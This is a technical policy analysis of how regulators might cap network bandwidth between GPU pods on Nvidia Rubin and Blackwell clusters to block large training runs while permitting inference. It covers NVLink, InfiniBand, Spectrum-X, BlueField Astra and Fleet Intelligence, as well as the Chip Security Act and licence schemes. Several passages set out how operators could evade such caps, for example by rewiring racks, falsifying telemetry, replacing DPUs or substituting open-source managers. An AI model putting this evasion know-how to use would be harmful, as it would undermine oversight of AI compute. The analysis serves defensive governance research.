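Suppose a developer wants to finish a training run of 10^27 operations in 90 days. Chu and colleagues put the Rubin GPU at 35 × 10^15 operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic. At 40 per cent of that speed, one NVL72 rack would complete about 8 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, so the developer would need about 128 racks. The racks would exchange gradients through the SuperNICs, so a limit of 72 GPUs per NVLink domain would not affect the run.

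A lower limit would not stop it either. If a regulator allowed only eight GPUs per partition, each rack would split into nine partitions, but GPUs in different partitions could still exchange data through their SuperNICs, at less than a seventh of NVLink's speed. Developers trained frontier models on standard Hopper servers, which also had eight GPUs per NVLink domain. The limit would make training slower and more expensive, and engineers would have to go back to older ways of dividing the work.

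Inference would also be slower. Nvidia reports that some large mixture-of-experts models generate answers up to 2.3 times as fast over NVLink as over off-the-shelf Ethernet. Even if Nvidia's benchmark overstates the gain, small partitions would hinder the use that an inference-only rule is supposed to allow.

A single rack is also powerful enough to train a substantial model. RAND estimates that training BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations, which one Vera Rubin rack could perform in about a week at the same 40 per cent utilisation. A rule that exempts everything inside one NVLink domain therefore exempts training runs of a size that was notable in 2022.

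Control over NVLink is more useful for defining a pod than for capping a run. A limit on traffic between pods only works if the regulator knows how many GPUs sit behind each restricted link. If an operator secretly joined two racks by NVLink, a meter on the SuperNICs would miss the traffic between them. The GB200 generation makes this easier to check, because its switch trays come in models with and without ports for connecting to another chassis, and the controller reports each tray's model. Where such ports exist, the controller detects cables in the wrong ones and blocks all partition changes until someone fixes them. That check is for reliability, but it shows that the software can already enforce a wiring plan.

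### Larger domains

NVLink domains are already beginning to extend beyond a single rack. Nvidia's roadmap goes up to 1,152 GPUs in one domain, and *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026), describes the intermediate steps. Rubin Ultra and Feynman are the GPU generations that follow Rubin.

| Domain | Racks | GPU generation | Expected status |
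|---|---|---|---|
| NVL72 | 1 | Rubin | In production |
| NVL144 | 1, of a denser design | Rubin Ultra | On Nvidia's roadmap |
| NVL288 | 2 of the denser racks | Rubin Ultra | A concept among suppliers |
| NVL576 | 8 of the 72-GPU racks | Rubin Ultra | Low volumes, for testing |
| NVL1152 | 8 of the denser racks | Feynman | Years away and likely to change |

Legal texts need to use Nvidia's rack names carefully. Nvidia called the Vera Rubin rack NVL144 until December 2025, because it was counting the two processor dies in each GPU package separately. Chu and colleagues report that it then went back to counting packages. A rule that permitted "144 GPUs" would allow twice as much hardware if GPUs were counted by package instead of by die.

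With larger domains, each set of NVLink switches would connect more of a training run's GPUs. The run of 10^27 operations needs about 9,200 GPUs at Rubin's speed, which is 128 domains of 72 GPUs, 16 of 576 or eight of 1,152. If Nvidia keeps using one controller per domain, a regulator would have to secure only eight controllers with the largest domains, instead of 128 with the smallest. The NVLink switches would also carry traffic between racks, which they don't do today, so blocking that traffic at the switches would be a real restriction.

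The same growth makes each permitted pod more dangerous. If a rule defined a pod as one NVLink domain, the largest permitted pod would grow sixteenfold even if the rule stayed the same. A domain of 1,152 GPUs at Rubin's speed could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, and Feynman GPUs will presumably be faster. A rule should therefore limit each pod's computing power, or at least cap it at a fixed number of GPUs.

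An operator with a domain of 1,152 GPUs and a limit of 72 per pod would have to divide the domain into 16 partitions, and only software would separate those pods on NVLink. Someone with the administrator's certificate could merge them in seconds, whereas merging 16 separate racks would take new switches and cables that an inspector could see. For the larger systems, a regulator could require operators to leave out the connections between racks, and an inspector could confirm that the cables are missing without trusting the controller. Patel and colleagues expect NVL576 to use copper inside each rack and optical links between racks, so without the optical links it should amount to eight separate racks of 72 GPUs.

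## Enforcing the rule between racks, on InfiniBand and Spectrum-X

The racks in a large training run exchange gradients over the scale-out network, so a limit there would restrict the run directly. How an operator could set that limit depends on which of Nvidia's two networks the cluster uses. On InfiniBand, one central program controls which machines can communicate, while on Spectrum-X Ethernet most control happens in the switches and SuperNICs, packet by packet.

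### InfiniBand's central manager

An InfiniBand network carries no ordinary traffic until its subnet manager has configured it. The subnet manager, which Nvidia also adapted for NVLink, configures every switch and network card, then keeps checking for changes. Backup copies can stand by, but only one copy manages the network at a time. Nvidia's InfiniBand security guide explains that a device accepts new settings only from a manager that has the right management key, a number that the manager gave the device earlier.

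Every data packet carries a second number, the partition key, which separates groups of machines as it does on NVLink. The key has 16 bits, of which 15 identify a partition and the other marks the sender as a full or limited member. The receiving card discards any packet whose key doesn't match its table, and the switch port next to the card can make the same check. Only the subnet manager can fill in those tables, so a program can't move its machine into another partition.

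The two kinds of partition membership would suit a rule that allows inference but not large training runs. Limited members of a partition can exchange data with its full members but not with each other. If the storage servers are on the same network, an operator could make them full members and every GPU's network card a limited member. Each GPU could then load a model, but none could send gradients to another over InfiniBand. Nvidia's practical guidelines already recommend this pattern for a cluster's default partition, with the management servers as full members. Cards can belong to several partitions, so a pod larger than one rack could have its own partition. Nvidia intends partitions for separating customers, and using them to restrict training is an extrapolation. The restriction would fail if a storage server relayed gradients between pods.

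Partition keys can only allow or block traffic, so an operator who wanted to cap traffic between pods at a low rate would need another mechanism.

The keys are also weaker than Nvidia's marketing suggests. They are access tokens and play no part in encryption, according to the security guide, and a device that presents the right number passes the check. Yet an Nvidia article from June 2026 describes tenants as "cryptographically and logically separated".

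The subnet manager identifies a device by a 64-bit identifier stored in the device's own flash memory, and Nvidia warns that an untrusted card could report a false one. Nvidia's remedy is a static topology file, which lists what should be at the other end of every switch port and whether that link should be active. The manager compares the network with the file on each sweep and can isolate any device that isn't listed. For a regulator, the file is close to a ready-made declaration of the cluster's wiring, but the cloud provider writes it and has to update it after every change, and large clusters replace parts constantly. An inspector would therefore need to compare the file with the actual cables.

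### UFM and its open-source relative

Administrators control the subnet manager through Nvidia's Unified Fabric Manager (UFM). Since June 2026, UFM has offered three security profiles, so they can choose one instead of setting each key by hand. The basic profile is for a cluster with a single tenant. The other two are for clouds that rent out bare-metal machines, meaning whole computers with no virtualisation layer. The stricter of these adds a rate limiter and protection for all the management keys. The limiter covers only the packets that machines send to the management software, so it wouldn't slow an exchange of gradients.

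Cloud companies need these profiles because a bare-metal tenant has full administrator rights on the machine. Oracle, which rents out GB200 clusters on InfiniBand, writes that the technology wasn't designed for hostile tenants. Oracle added partitions, checks on identity and topology, and extra protection for the management software.

UFM can also check its own configuration and, according to Nvidia's manual, produce a report of errors and warnings about the subnet manager's settings and the partitions. An inspector could ask for a copy, but the operator runs the software that produces it.

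An operator could probably run InfiniBand without UFM, because UFM's subnet manager is a version of OpenSM, which is also available as open source. NVIDIA's *infini band setup* guide has the operator configure both UFM and OpenSM, and sets a minimum UFM version for secure sites with several tenants. It is less clear whether open-source OpenSM alone could run a frontier-scale cluster well. The operator might lose features such as summing gradients in the switches, which a separate Nvidia-specific manager controls, though a developer determined to break a rule might accept that loss.

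An operator could easily escape a limit that existed only in UFM, because the operator sets the management keys and could give them to other software. InfiniBand also lets a new manager take over after the old one stops responding, unless the administrator has turned this off. Operators want that feature because a crashed server could otherwise leave the network without a manager. A regulator would instead want the network to stop or slow when the approved manager disappears. For that to happen, Nvidia would have to build the limit into the firmware of the switches or cards.

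### Spectrum-X splits the work between switches and SuperNICs

*NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia's Ethernet system works in GB300 clusters. Each 800 Gb/s SuperNIC splits its connection into four 200 Gb/s links, each going to a separate plane. The switches and the SuperNICs control different parts of a packet's journey.

| Decision | Where | Based on | Speed of reaction |
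|---|---|---|---|
| Path within a plane | Switch | Length of the queue at each port | Hundreds of nanoseconds |
| Sending rate to each destination | SuperNIC | Round-trip times and congestion warnings | About one round trip |
| Choice of plane | SuperNIC | Permitted rate on each plane, then the card's own queues | A few round trips |

Nvidia put these decisions in hardware because many transfers finish in about 100 microseconds, before software could respond. When Khashab and colleagues cut one of a card's four links, the card moved its traffic to the other three in under 3 milliseconds, while a software balancer took 1.08 seconds.

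A slower system based on BGP, a protocol that switches use to exchange routes, handles permanent faults. Spectrum-X has no direct equivalent of the subnet manager, so an operator has to apply a rule on many switches or cards instead of in one set of tables. Management software can automate this, including software from companies other than Nvidia. Netris (2026), for example, sells a product that configures BlueField DPUs together with the Ethernet network and can isolate anything from a full rack to a single GPU.

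The SuperNIC is the more natural place for a bandwidth cap on this network, because it already calculates how fast it may send to each destination. A cap could limit that rate, but it would have to apply to the total across all destinations. In the example cluster of 100 Vera Rubin racks, each GPU can reach 7,128 GPUs outside its own rack. If the cap were 1 Mb/s per destination, one GPU could still send 7 Gb/s in total, and its rack 513 Gb/s.

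The cap must also cover every plane. If an operator throttled only one, the SuperNICs would treat it as congested and move its traffic to the others within microseconds, using a feature Nvidia designed to survive faults.

Throttling at a switch port has a different drawback, because a port held to a tiny fraction of its normal speed would be permanently congested. Spectrum-X is designed not to drop packets, so a switch with full buffers signals the sender to pause. The SuperNICs should slow down before these pauses spread to other traffic, but Khashab and colleagues treat a persistently slow receiver as a fault that engineers must fix at its source. A limit at the sender prevents a queue from building up at the port.

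The design of Spectrum-X also conflicts with pods. Its designers want a job to run equally well wherever the scheduler places it, so the network offers full speed between any two GPUs. In tests with a DeepSeek-V3 training job, a step took 667 milliseconds when the job ran alone and 668 with heavy traffic from other machines. On ordinary Ethernet, the same interference lengthened a step from 735 milliseconds to 1.18 seconds. A pod on Spectrum-X would exist only in the network's settings unless the operator also changed the cables.

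The telemetry would be more useful to a regulator. The switches and cards can sample every 100 microseconds to 10 milliseconds, and the switches can record the distribution of speeds from one microsecond to the next. When GPUs wait for one another in a tightly coupled job, the cards of the healthy machines alternate between full speed and idle. Khashab and colleagues use this pattern to find a machine that is slowing the others. An inspector could use it as a sign that many racks are working in step, although some inference across racks might look similar.

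All these results come from Nvidia, whose largest test cluster had 1,152 GPUs. The company also simulated larger clusters and reports production systems with more than a million GPUs in total. The tests measured speed and recovery from faults, and did not cover an operator tampering with the network.

### BlueField Astra

On most clusters, software on the host computer configures the SuperNICs. This is a problem for a company that rents out bare-metal machines, because the tenant controls the host. On Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's BlueField Astra moves this configuration to the BlueField-4 DPU in each compute tray.

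Nvidia's article on Astra describes a dedicated connection between the DPU and each of the tray's SuperNICs. The cloud provider sends instructions to the DPU through a separate management port. Software on the DPU's processors turns these instructions into settings that the SuperNICs enforce in hardware. The tenant can use the SuperNICs to move data but can't see or change their settings. The provider can run the same software for both networks, with one service for routing north-south traffic, another for directing traffic between GPUs, and others for security monitoring, storage and device management.

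The DPU only writes the rules, and GPU data doesn't pass through it on the way to other racks. Routing the data through the DPU could slow it down, because the DPU's port runs at 800 Gb/s, while the tray's eight SuperNICs can send a combined 6.4 Tb/s.

Nvidia writes that with Astra the DPU "controls all network I/O to and from the compute node". Its article discusses north-south and east-west traffic, so the phrase leaves out NVLink, which also connects the tray to the rest of the rack. So Astra couldn't stop an operator from joining racks by NVLink where the hardware allows it. The article describes Astra only for Ethernet and doesn't mention InfiniBand.

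An operator could write a cap for each tray roughly as follows:

1. The regulator approves a list of the trays in each pod and a total rate for traffic leaving the pod.
2. Software on each DPU separates destinations inside the pod from all others.
3. The DPU gives the tray's SuperNICs a share of the total for outside destinations, and applies the rest of the tray's share to its own north-south port.
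4. The SuperNICs hold back any traffic above their share.
5. The DPU reads the counters and reports them without going through the host computer.

The cap has to include the DPU's own port because the north-south network is fast enough to train over. The 18 DPUs in a rack can together send 1.8 TB/s, so even with its SuperNICs disconnected, a rack could send the 2 TB gradient of a trillion-weight model in about 1.1 seconds.

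Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from a company that is developing such a system, recommends allowing each rack 1 Gb/s in each direction. (The value comes from an appendix that Anthropic's Claude generated; the section on limits examines what the right value might be.) An equal split would give each tray about 56 Mb/s, or less than a hundred-thousandth of what its network cards can carry. It would also be inefficient, because one tray might need most of the rack's allowance while the other 17 needed almost none. The DPUs could share the allowance and adjust the split continuously, but then each would depend on truthful reports from the others.

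Nvidia doesn't list a bandwidth cap among Astra's functions. Its software for traffic between GPUs is based on Open vSwitch, an open-source program whose standard version can limit rates. Someone would have to test whether Nvidia's version can hold such fast cards to such a low rate.

### Who controls Astra

Astra protects the cloud provider from its tenants. The provider's software runs on the DPU, and its staff write the policies and keep the logs. Nothing in the published design stops them from raising a cap they have set. Nvidia advertises "clearer audit trails", but a regulator auditing the provider would be relying on records that the provider controls.

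How much this matters depends on who owns the cluster. If a developer rents racks from an independent cloud company, Astra would let that company enforce a cap that the developer couldn't remove, though the company would still have a commercial reason to please a large customer. If the developer owns the cluster, its own employees would administer the restriction on its training runs.

To bind the operator, Nvidia could change the SuperNIC's firmware so that the card accepts a new cap only if the regulator has signed it. The card would also have to drop to its lowest permitted speed whenever it had no valid policy. Otherwise an operator could remove the limit by replacing the BlueField-4 module, which most of the largest cloud companies will probably replace anyway. The DPU would also need to attest to its software, so that an inspector could tell whether the counters came from the approved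 version.

Older racks lack Astra, but some have the previous DPU, BlueField-3, which NVIDIA's *Networking Solutions* documentation describes as a router that runs on the card's own processors. An operator could perhaps add a cap on north-south traffic on that card without new hardware, but would need another method for the SuperNICs.

### The prototypes so far

Amodo Design, an engineering firm, built a prototype of tray-level bandwidth limiting on DPUs in 2026. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, treat it as a success but mention it only briefly and don't report which DPU Amodo used, what limit it achieved or how Amodo tested it. The prototype is some evidence that a DPU can limit a tray's traffic, but not that the limit would hold on a Vera Rubin rack or against an operator trying to remove it. In a separate project, described in Amodo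 Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, the processors on a BlueField-3 were too slow to fingerprint traffic at 400 Gb/s, which is a reason to use fixed circuits for rate limiting where possible.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a simpler system and published it in full. They used two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 GPUs from 2020, joined by one 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. A program on each server read the network counters and sent them to a database, which raised an alert when traffic passed a threshold but didn't block anything. The system distinguished their training jobs from their inference jobs, and they estimate that a company could install something similar in a couple of person-weeks.

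They acknowledge that the software is "trivially spoofable" because the prover controls the machines that produce the measurements. The program took a reading only every 15 seconds, so it could miss a short burst, and they recommend an additional alert based on the total over an hour. It also monitored only the links that their own jobs used, so it would have missed traffic on a management network. A DPU could keep a tenant from tampering with the measurements, and Spectrum-X hardware can sample far more often, but neither would help if the operator falsified the reports.

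### Where to put the cap

The cap could go in the SuperNICs, in the first switch outside the rack (often called a top-of-rack or leaf switch), or on a single uplink that carries all traffic in and out of the rack. The table compares these options for the 100-rack example, with two planes for GPU traffic and 72 rack-facing ports on each switch.

| | SuperNIC, set by the DPU | First switch | Single rack uplink |
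|---|---|---|---|
| Devices to secure | 14,400 SuperNICs and 1,800 DPUs | 200 switches for GPU traffic and about 25 for north-south traffic | 100 traffic limiters |
| Retrofit | Easiest on racks with Astra | New settings on existing switches | New cabling, with standard parts |
| Legitimate work | Can exempt chosen destinations | Can exempt chosen links, but may cause congestion | Slows everything between racks |
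| If the operator rewires | The cap stays with the card | A cable that avoids the switch avoids the cap | A second cable out of the rack avoids the cap |
| If the operator replaces the part | The new card must refuse to run without an approved policy | The new switch starts without the cap | Inspectors can seal and watch the part |

Lucid Computing's design uses the single uplink. Each pod is just large enough to serve a model of a fixed maximum size. The company's example is one GB200 NVL72 rack. A device at the pod's boundary limits the average data rate over a minute. If neither side trusts the other's hardware, the two sides could each supply a limiter and connect them in series, which would double the number of devices to 200. Lucid Computing hasn't built the system yet but plans a proof of concept at a partner's cluster.

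A cap this low could be enforced with very simple equipment. An operator could leave the SuperNICs disconnected and join the rack's trays through a small switch whose only outside link was an ordinary 1 Gb/s port, which can't run faster whatever its settings are. An inspector would need to confirm the port's type and check that no other link left the rack, but wouldn't have to trust any of Nvidia's firmware.

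Legitimate work would suffer much more, starting with loading a model. The brief's example has 6 TB of weights, which would take more than 13 hours to load at 1 Gb/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing occasional bursts at higher speed, as Scher and Thiergart also do, and loading weights from a server that the verifier trusts and that checks them first. They also point out that loading moves data in only one direction. Data-parallel training needs both, so a regulator could set a looser limit on data entering a rack than on data leaving it.

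Limiting links between racks to 1 Gb/s would disrupt some efficient ways of serving models. When operators split serving into two stages, KV caches pass between racks, and a 1 Gb/s link is far too slow for them. A cap in the SuperNICs could exempt an approved pair of racks, but each exemption would also let training data move quickly between them.

Lucid Computing also makes it harder for pods to cooperate by having a router send each request to a random pod out of at least 100. Pods can't receive traffic in any other way, so a pod that tried to pass intermediate results to a particular other pod would succeed about once in 100 attempts. This restriction would also inconvenience honest users. The next message in a conversation would usually reach a rack with no cache of the earlier ones, so that rack would have to process the whole conversation again. Web searches and code execution would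 have to run outside the pod. Lucid Computing expects ordinary text generation to adapt fairly easily, but considers interactive debugging, fine-tuning and direct access to data stores much harder to accommodate.

Rewiring is the main threat to a cap at the switch or the uplink, because both depend on the regulator knowing where every cable goes. InfiniBand's topology file could reveal an unexpected device on a managed switch, but not a separate network with no managed switches. Lucid Computing therefore calls for physical safeguards much like Scher and Thiergart's, plus purpose-built server enclosures. A cap in the SuperNIC keeps working if the cables are moved, but it covers only the cards the regulator knows about, so inspectors would still have to check the trays for extra cards.

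The SuperNIC suits a cloud company that wants to restrict its tenants, because the company already controls the DPUs and the building and can make exceptions for honest customers. The single uplink is more dependable for restricting the operator itself, because inspectors can see most of what they need to check. A regulator could use both in a rented cluster. The uplink would set a limit that the cloud company couldn't raise, and Astra would divide that allowance among the tenants.

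## Enforcing the rule through cluster management software

A regulator could also put a rule in the software that operators use to manage their clusters. This would need no new switches or cables and could take effect quickly, but operators can replace most of this software.

### Which software a cluster can't run without

Nvidia's main management product is Mission Control, which it sells to operators of its large rack systems. Mission Control adds fault recovery and power monitoring to two older products, Base Command Manager and Run:ai. Base Command Manager installs the operating system on each machine, keeps an inventory and checks for faults. Run:ai divides GPUs among teams on clusters that use Kubernetes, a popular open-source system for running programs across many machines.

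A cluster can run without any of the three. Open-source tools can install operating systems and keep inventories, and the largest cloud companies mostly use their own software. Nvidia bought Run:ai in December 2024 and later published its scheduler as open source, so an operator can keep using the scheduler without a contract.

Slurm, the scheduler that Meta used on its research clusters, is open source too. In December 2025 Nvidia bought SchedMD, the company that leads Slurm's development, and promised to keep Slurm open and vendor-neutral. Nvidia now decides what goes into the official version, but anyone may modify Slurm and run the modified version. If Nvidia added a compulsory limit, an operator could delete it or stay on an older release.

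The software that an operator can't easily replace is closer to the hardware.

| Software | What it does | Can the operator do without it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware | Starts and controls the chip | No; the GPU accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed |
| GPU driver and CUDA libraries | Let programs use the GPU | Not in practice, though Nvidia publishes the source code of the driver's kernel modules |
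| NVLink controller | Sets up NVLink in an NVL72 rack | No documented replacement |
| InfiniBand subnet manager | Sets up the InfiniBand network | Needs one, but an open-source version exists |
| Slurm, or Run:ai on Kubernetes | Decides which job runs where | Needs a scheduler, but can choose or modify one |
| Base Command Manager, Mission Control | Install, monitor and repair machines | Yes |
| DCGM and GPUd | Read the GPUs' health and activity | Yes, though faults become harder to find |

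### A limit in the scheduler

Slurm can already cap the number of GPUs in each job or across all of a customer's jobs. An administrator could set the per-job cap at 72, which would leave room for one copy of a model in each rack. This cap alone would not stop a large training run, because a user could submit 128 jobs of 72 GPUs each and have them exchange gradients over the network. A cap on the customer's total would prevent that but would also block a large inference service.

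The scheduler would work better in combination with the network controls. When a job starts, Slurm can run a script that puts the job's machines into their own network partition, so that separate jobs can't reach one another. A cloud company could restrict its tenants this way, but not its own administrators, who can bypass the scheduler.

### Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence, a free service that reports on data-centre GPUs, is the closest thing Nvidia already offers to a regulator's monitoring system. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each host computer. According to Nvidia's article introducing the service, the agent collects readings from the host, its GPUs, NVLink and the network, and streams them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The readings include power, temperature, errors and how busy each GPU is. The service works with any scheduler.

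The agent is read-only, so it can't stop a job or change a setting. It collects data about the machine's condition, which would not include a customer's program or the data it uses. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check this.

The service also uses attestation to check each GPU's identity and firmware, daily or on demand. The agent sends the GPU's signed measurements to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail.

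Attestation works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. Hopper GPUs can join Fleet Intelligence and send readings, but attestation can't verify their identity, so a regulator that relied on the service would have weaker evidence about them.

Nvidia's introductory article doesn't describe how the service finds a GPU's location. The best public account is a December 2025 report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, written before the service was released. According to an Nvidia official, the software would estimate a chip's location by timing messages to and from Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet-based services do. Unnamed sources expected this to indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia didn't say how accurate the estimate would be in kilometres.

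Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 100 km between the GPU and the server. If a GPU responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 500 km away and can't be in China, whose southernmost province, Hainan, is about 2,000 km from Singapore. A response after 30 milliseconds shows much less, because the GPU could be in Hainan or in Singapore on a slow connection. Location is even harder to verify in countries that border China. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the border, so even a 2-millisecond response to a server there would not show which side of the border the GPU is on.

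An operator can delay a GPU's answer but can't make it arrive sooner than light allows. That protection depends on the GPU signing a fresh random number and on Nvidia's server doing the timing. Signing adds to the measured delay, so if it takes 10 milliseconds, the possible radius grows by 1,000 km unless Nvidia corrects for it.

Locating hardware by network delay is of little help in enforcing a limit on training. The delays to two racks 100 metres apart differ by about a microsecond, which ordinary network variation would hide. The method might show that both are in Malaysia, but not that they belong to the same cluster.

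### The requirement of November 2026

Fleet Intelligence was optional when it first became public. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it "will require" the tool for non-US neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs). Nvidia says this will let customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by BIS, the US export-control agency. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

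The passage on Fleet Intelligence gives no start date and no penalty for refusing. It also doesn't specify whether "non-US" refers to where a company is headquartered or where its data centres are. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, takes it to mean cloud providers outside the US. Neither reading covers a developer that owns its cluster. The big general-purpose cloud companies may also be excluded, because they are not usually called neoclouds.

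Nvidia said the service currently covers more than 100,000 GPUs, or roughly 1,400 racks of 72. That is far more than any prototype of a bandwidth limit has covered, but a small part of what Nvidia has sold. Nvidia's own cloud service alone uses hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The 100,000 were also enrolled before the requirement, presumably by customers who wanted the service, so the figure is little evidence of how well the software would work with a reluctant customer.

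### Tracking, kill switches and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's new requirement is a change from its earlier public position. In 2025 Reuters reported that the company had claimed it could not track its products after selling them. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, disagreed and told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already in the chips.

China raised the opposite complaint that summer, accusing Nvidia of building tracking and remote shutdown into its chips. Nvidia denied having backdoors or kill switches and called a kill switch "an open invitation to disaster", according to heise online's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*. Nvidia has a commercial reason to take this position, since foreign customers may avoid chips that Washington could turn off. The security argument is still serious, because anyone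 who stole the shutdown key could disable thousands of customers at once.

The main bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require only tracking, which doesn't need a kill switch. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025 to detect smuggling of exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would cost the government $12 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money.

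The committee's text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism must allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as is practicable with techniques available when the act passes. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, so Commerce could choose signals that show a chip's location or periodic inspections. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, and that an operator with advance notice could move the evidence before inspectors arrive. That criticism is sound, although the text doesn't stop Commerce from ordering surprise visits.

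The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November, Foster told MIT Technology Review that when he raised technical safeguards privately with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing (interview summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this.

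The only evidence of those conversations is the account of Foster, who sponsors the bill. But Nvidia's own announcement less than three weeks later makes it hard to argue that verifying location is infeasible when the customer cooperates. It still seems fair to call verification "untested" for customers who don't. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, even Nvidia's chief executive (Huang, 2026) says only that Fleet Intelligence helps detect and prevent smuggling, and he concedes that no company can stop smuggling alone.

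The act is not yet law. On the day of Huang's testimony, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that this was the last approval needed and that the text could appear within days. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing had already objected when the plan emerged in July.

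If it passes in this form, the act will apply to the location of exported chips. It won't cover clusters in the United States or what any chip computes. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. That would be closer to the renewable permission discussed earlier, but it is unclear from the summary of his interview whether the chip itself would check the licence or the licence would be a legal document like a driving licence.

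### What the reports can prove

Attestation is the strongest evidence Fleet Intelligence produces. If a Blackwell GPU passes, Nvidia can be fairly confident that a genuine chip with approved firmware answered, unless someone has extracted the chip's key.

Power and activity readings are easier to fake than firmware measurements. Nvidia describes the GPU signing its firmware measurements, but not the other readings, which reach Nvidia through an agent on the operator's computer. An operator could modify the agent to report that a busy GPU was idle. Publishing the agent's source code makes this a little easier, though a determined operator could do it without the code. New firmware could make the GPU sign its activity counters too.

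If the readings haven't been falsified, a regulator could use them, like the Spectrum-X telemetry, to detect thousands of GPUs working in step, though Nvidia doesn't list this among the service's functions. The readings don't identify who is using a GPU, so they wouldn't show whether a restricted company was renting one in an approved data centre over the internet. Tenants who rent whole machines could also remove the agent.

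Fleet Intelligence also lets customers download reports on their GPUs and integrity results. An auditor should get those results directly from Nvidia, since a customer could edit a downloaded file.

The service's biggest gap is that, like any declaration, it covers only the machines that someone has enrolled. A smuggler has no reason to install the agent, and an operator hiding part of a cluster would leave it off those racks. To find such machines, Nvidia could compare the serial numbers of enrolled GPUs with its sales and delivery records, and ask buyers about any GPUs that were sold but not enrolled.

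Some GPUs will be missing for innocent reasons, such as being faulty, under repair or kept as spares. Suppose a regulator lets 1 per cent of GPUs go unreported at any time. In the example cluster of 7,200 GPUs, that is 72 GPUs, enough to hide a whole rack. Across 100,000 GPUs, it is nearly 14 racks. A regulator could shrink the allowance by asking operators to return broken GPUs or show them to an inspector. Checks that don't depend on the operator's software, covered in a later section, would help to find GPUs that are still unaccounted for.

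### Making silence costly

Contractual penalties are the easiest to introduce. Nvidia could refuse further sales, support or repairs to a customer whose GPUs stop reporting. That would be a serious threat to a neocloud, which needs each new generation of chips to stay competitive. It wouldn't deter a smuggler who never signed the contract, or a customer that already has all the chips it wants.

Enforcing a contract is also slow compared with a training run. The run of 10^27 operations described earlier takes 90 days on about 9,200 Rubin GPUs. If a customer had 30 days to explain the silence and another 60 to dispute the penalty, the model would be finished before Nvidia could act. The delay matters less for smuggling, where the aim is to find out where the chips went and stop supplying the buyer.

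Withholding updates would put pressure on an operator, but the cluster's existing software would keep working. The cluster would miss new features, bug fixes and security patches, but a developer could finish a training run without them. Nvidia offers its data-centre drivers for public download, so it would first have to restrict access, and other customers could still pass on copies. A lack of security patches would also make the model's weights easier to steal, which is a bad result for a regulator worried about dangerous models.

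An expiring licence would affect the cluster directly. Nvidia already uses one in its vGPU software, which shares a GPU among virtual machines and degrades performance if it can't obtain a licence. Nvidia designed this to stop customers from using the software without paying, not to resist a state or a large AI company.

The effect depends on which software expires. If the licence for Mission Control or Run:ai lapsed, the operator could move to Slurm. A check in the driver's open kernel modules would be easy to remove, so the check would have to be in the signed firmware, and Nvidia would also have to stop the GPU from accepting older firmware without it. Operators of GPUs already in use would have to install the new version, and would have little reason to unless a law, a contract or an update they needed required it.

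The length of the licence determines how much training can continue after a regulator withdraws permission. In the 90-day run, a fresh 30-day licence would allow another 3.3 × 10^26 operations, a third of the total. A seven-day licence would allow about 8 × 10^25. A time-limited licence would also require the GPU to have a clock that the operator couldn't turn back. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a licence for a fixed amount of computation, which wouldn't need such a clock.

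Short licences would make accidental stoppages more likely. If one renewal in 10,000 failed, a cluster of 9,200 GPUs would have about a 60 per cent chance of at least one failure in each round of renewals, and one missing GPU can halt a tightly coupled job. Operators would therefore need to renew well before the deadline to leave time for retries.

Nvidia's objection to kill switches also applies to expiring licences, but less strongly. Someone who stole the key used to sign licences could keep unauthorised GPUs running but couldn't use the key to turn off anyone else's. Customers could still lose the use of their GPUs if the licensing authority failed or refused renewals for political reasons. Slowing GPUs gradually after a licence expires would limit the damage from an outage, but it would also give a developer who ignored the rule more time to finish a training run.

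## Setting a bandwidth limit that stops training and allows inference

A regulator that caps the traffic between pods needs a limit low enough to stop them from training a large model together but high enough to let them serve customers. Published proposals range from 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) to 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) per pod, mostly because of different assumptions about how large and busy the pods are and how far developers can shrink training traffic.

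### The gap for a 671-billion-parameter model

DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, has 671 billion weights. In ordinary data-parallel training, each pod sends and receives a full gradient at every step. At two bytes per weight, the gradient is about 1.34 TB. With a step every 10 seconds, the link out of the pod has to carry about 134 GB/s in each direction.

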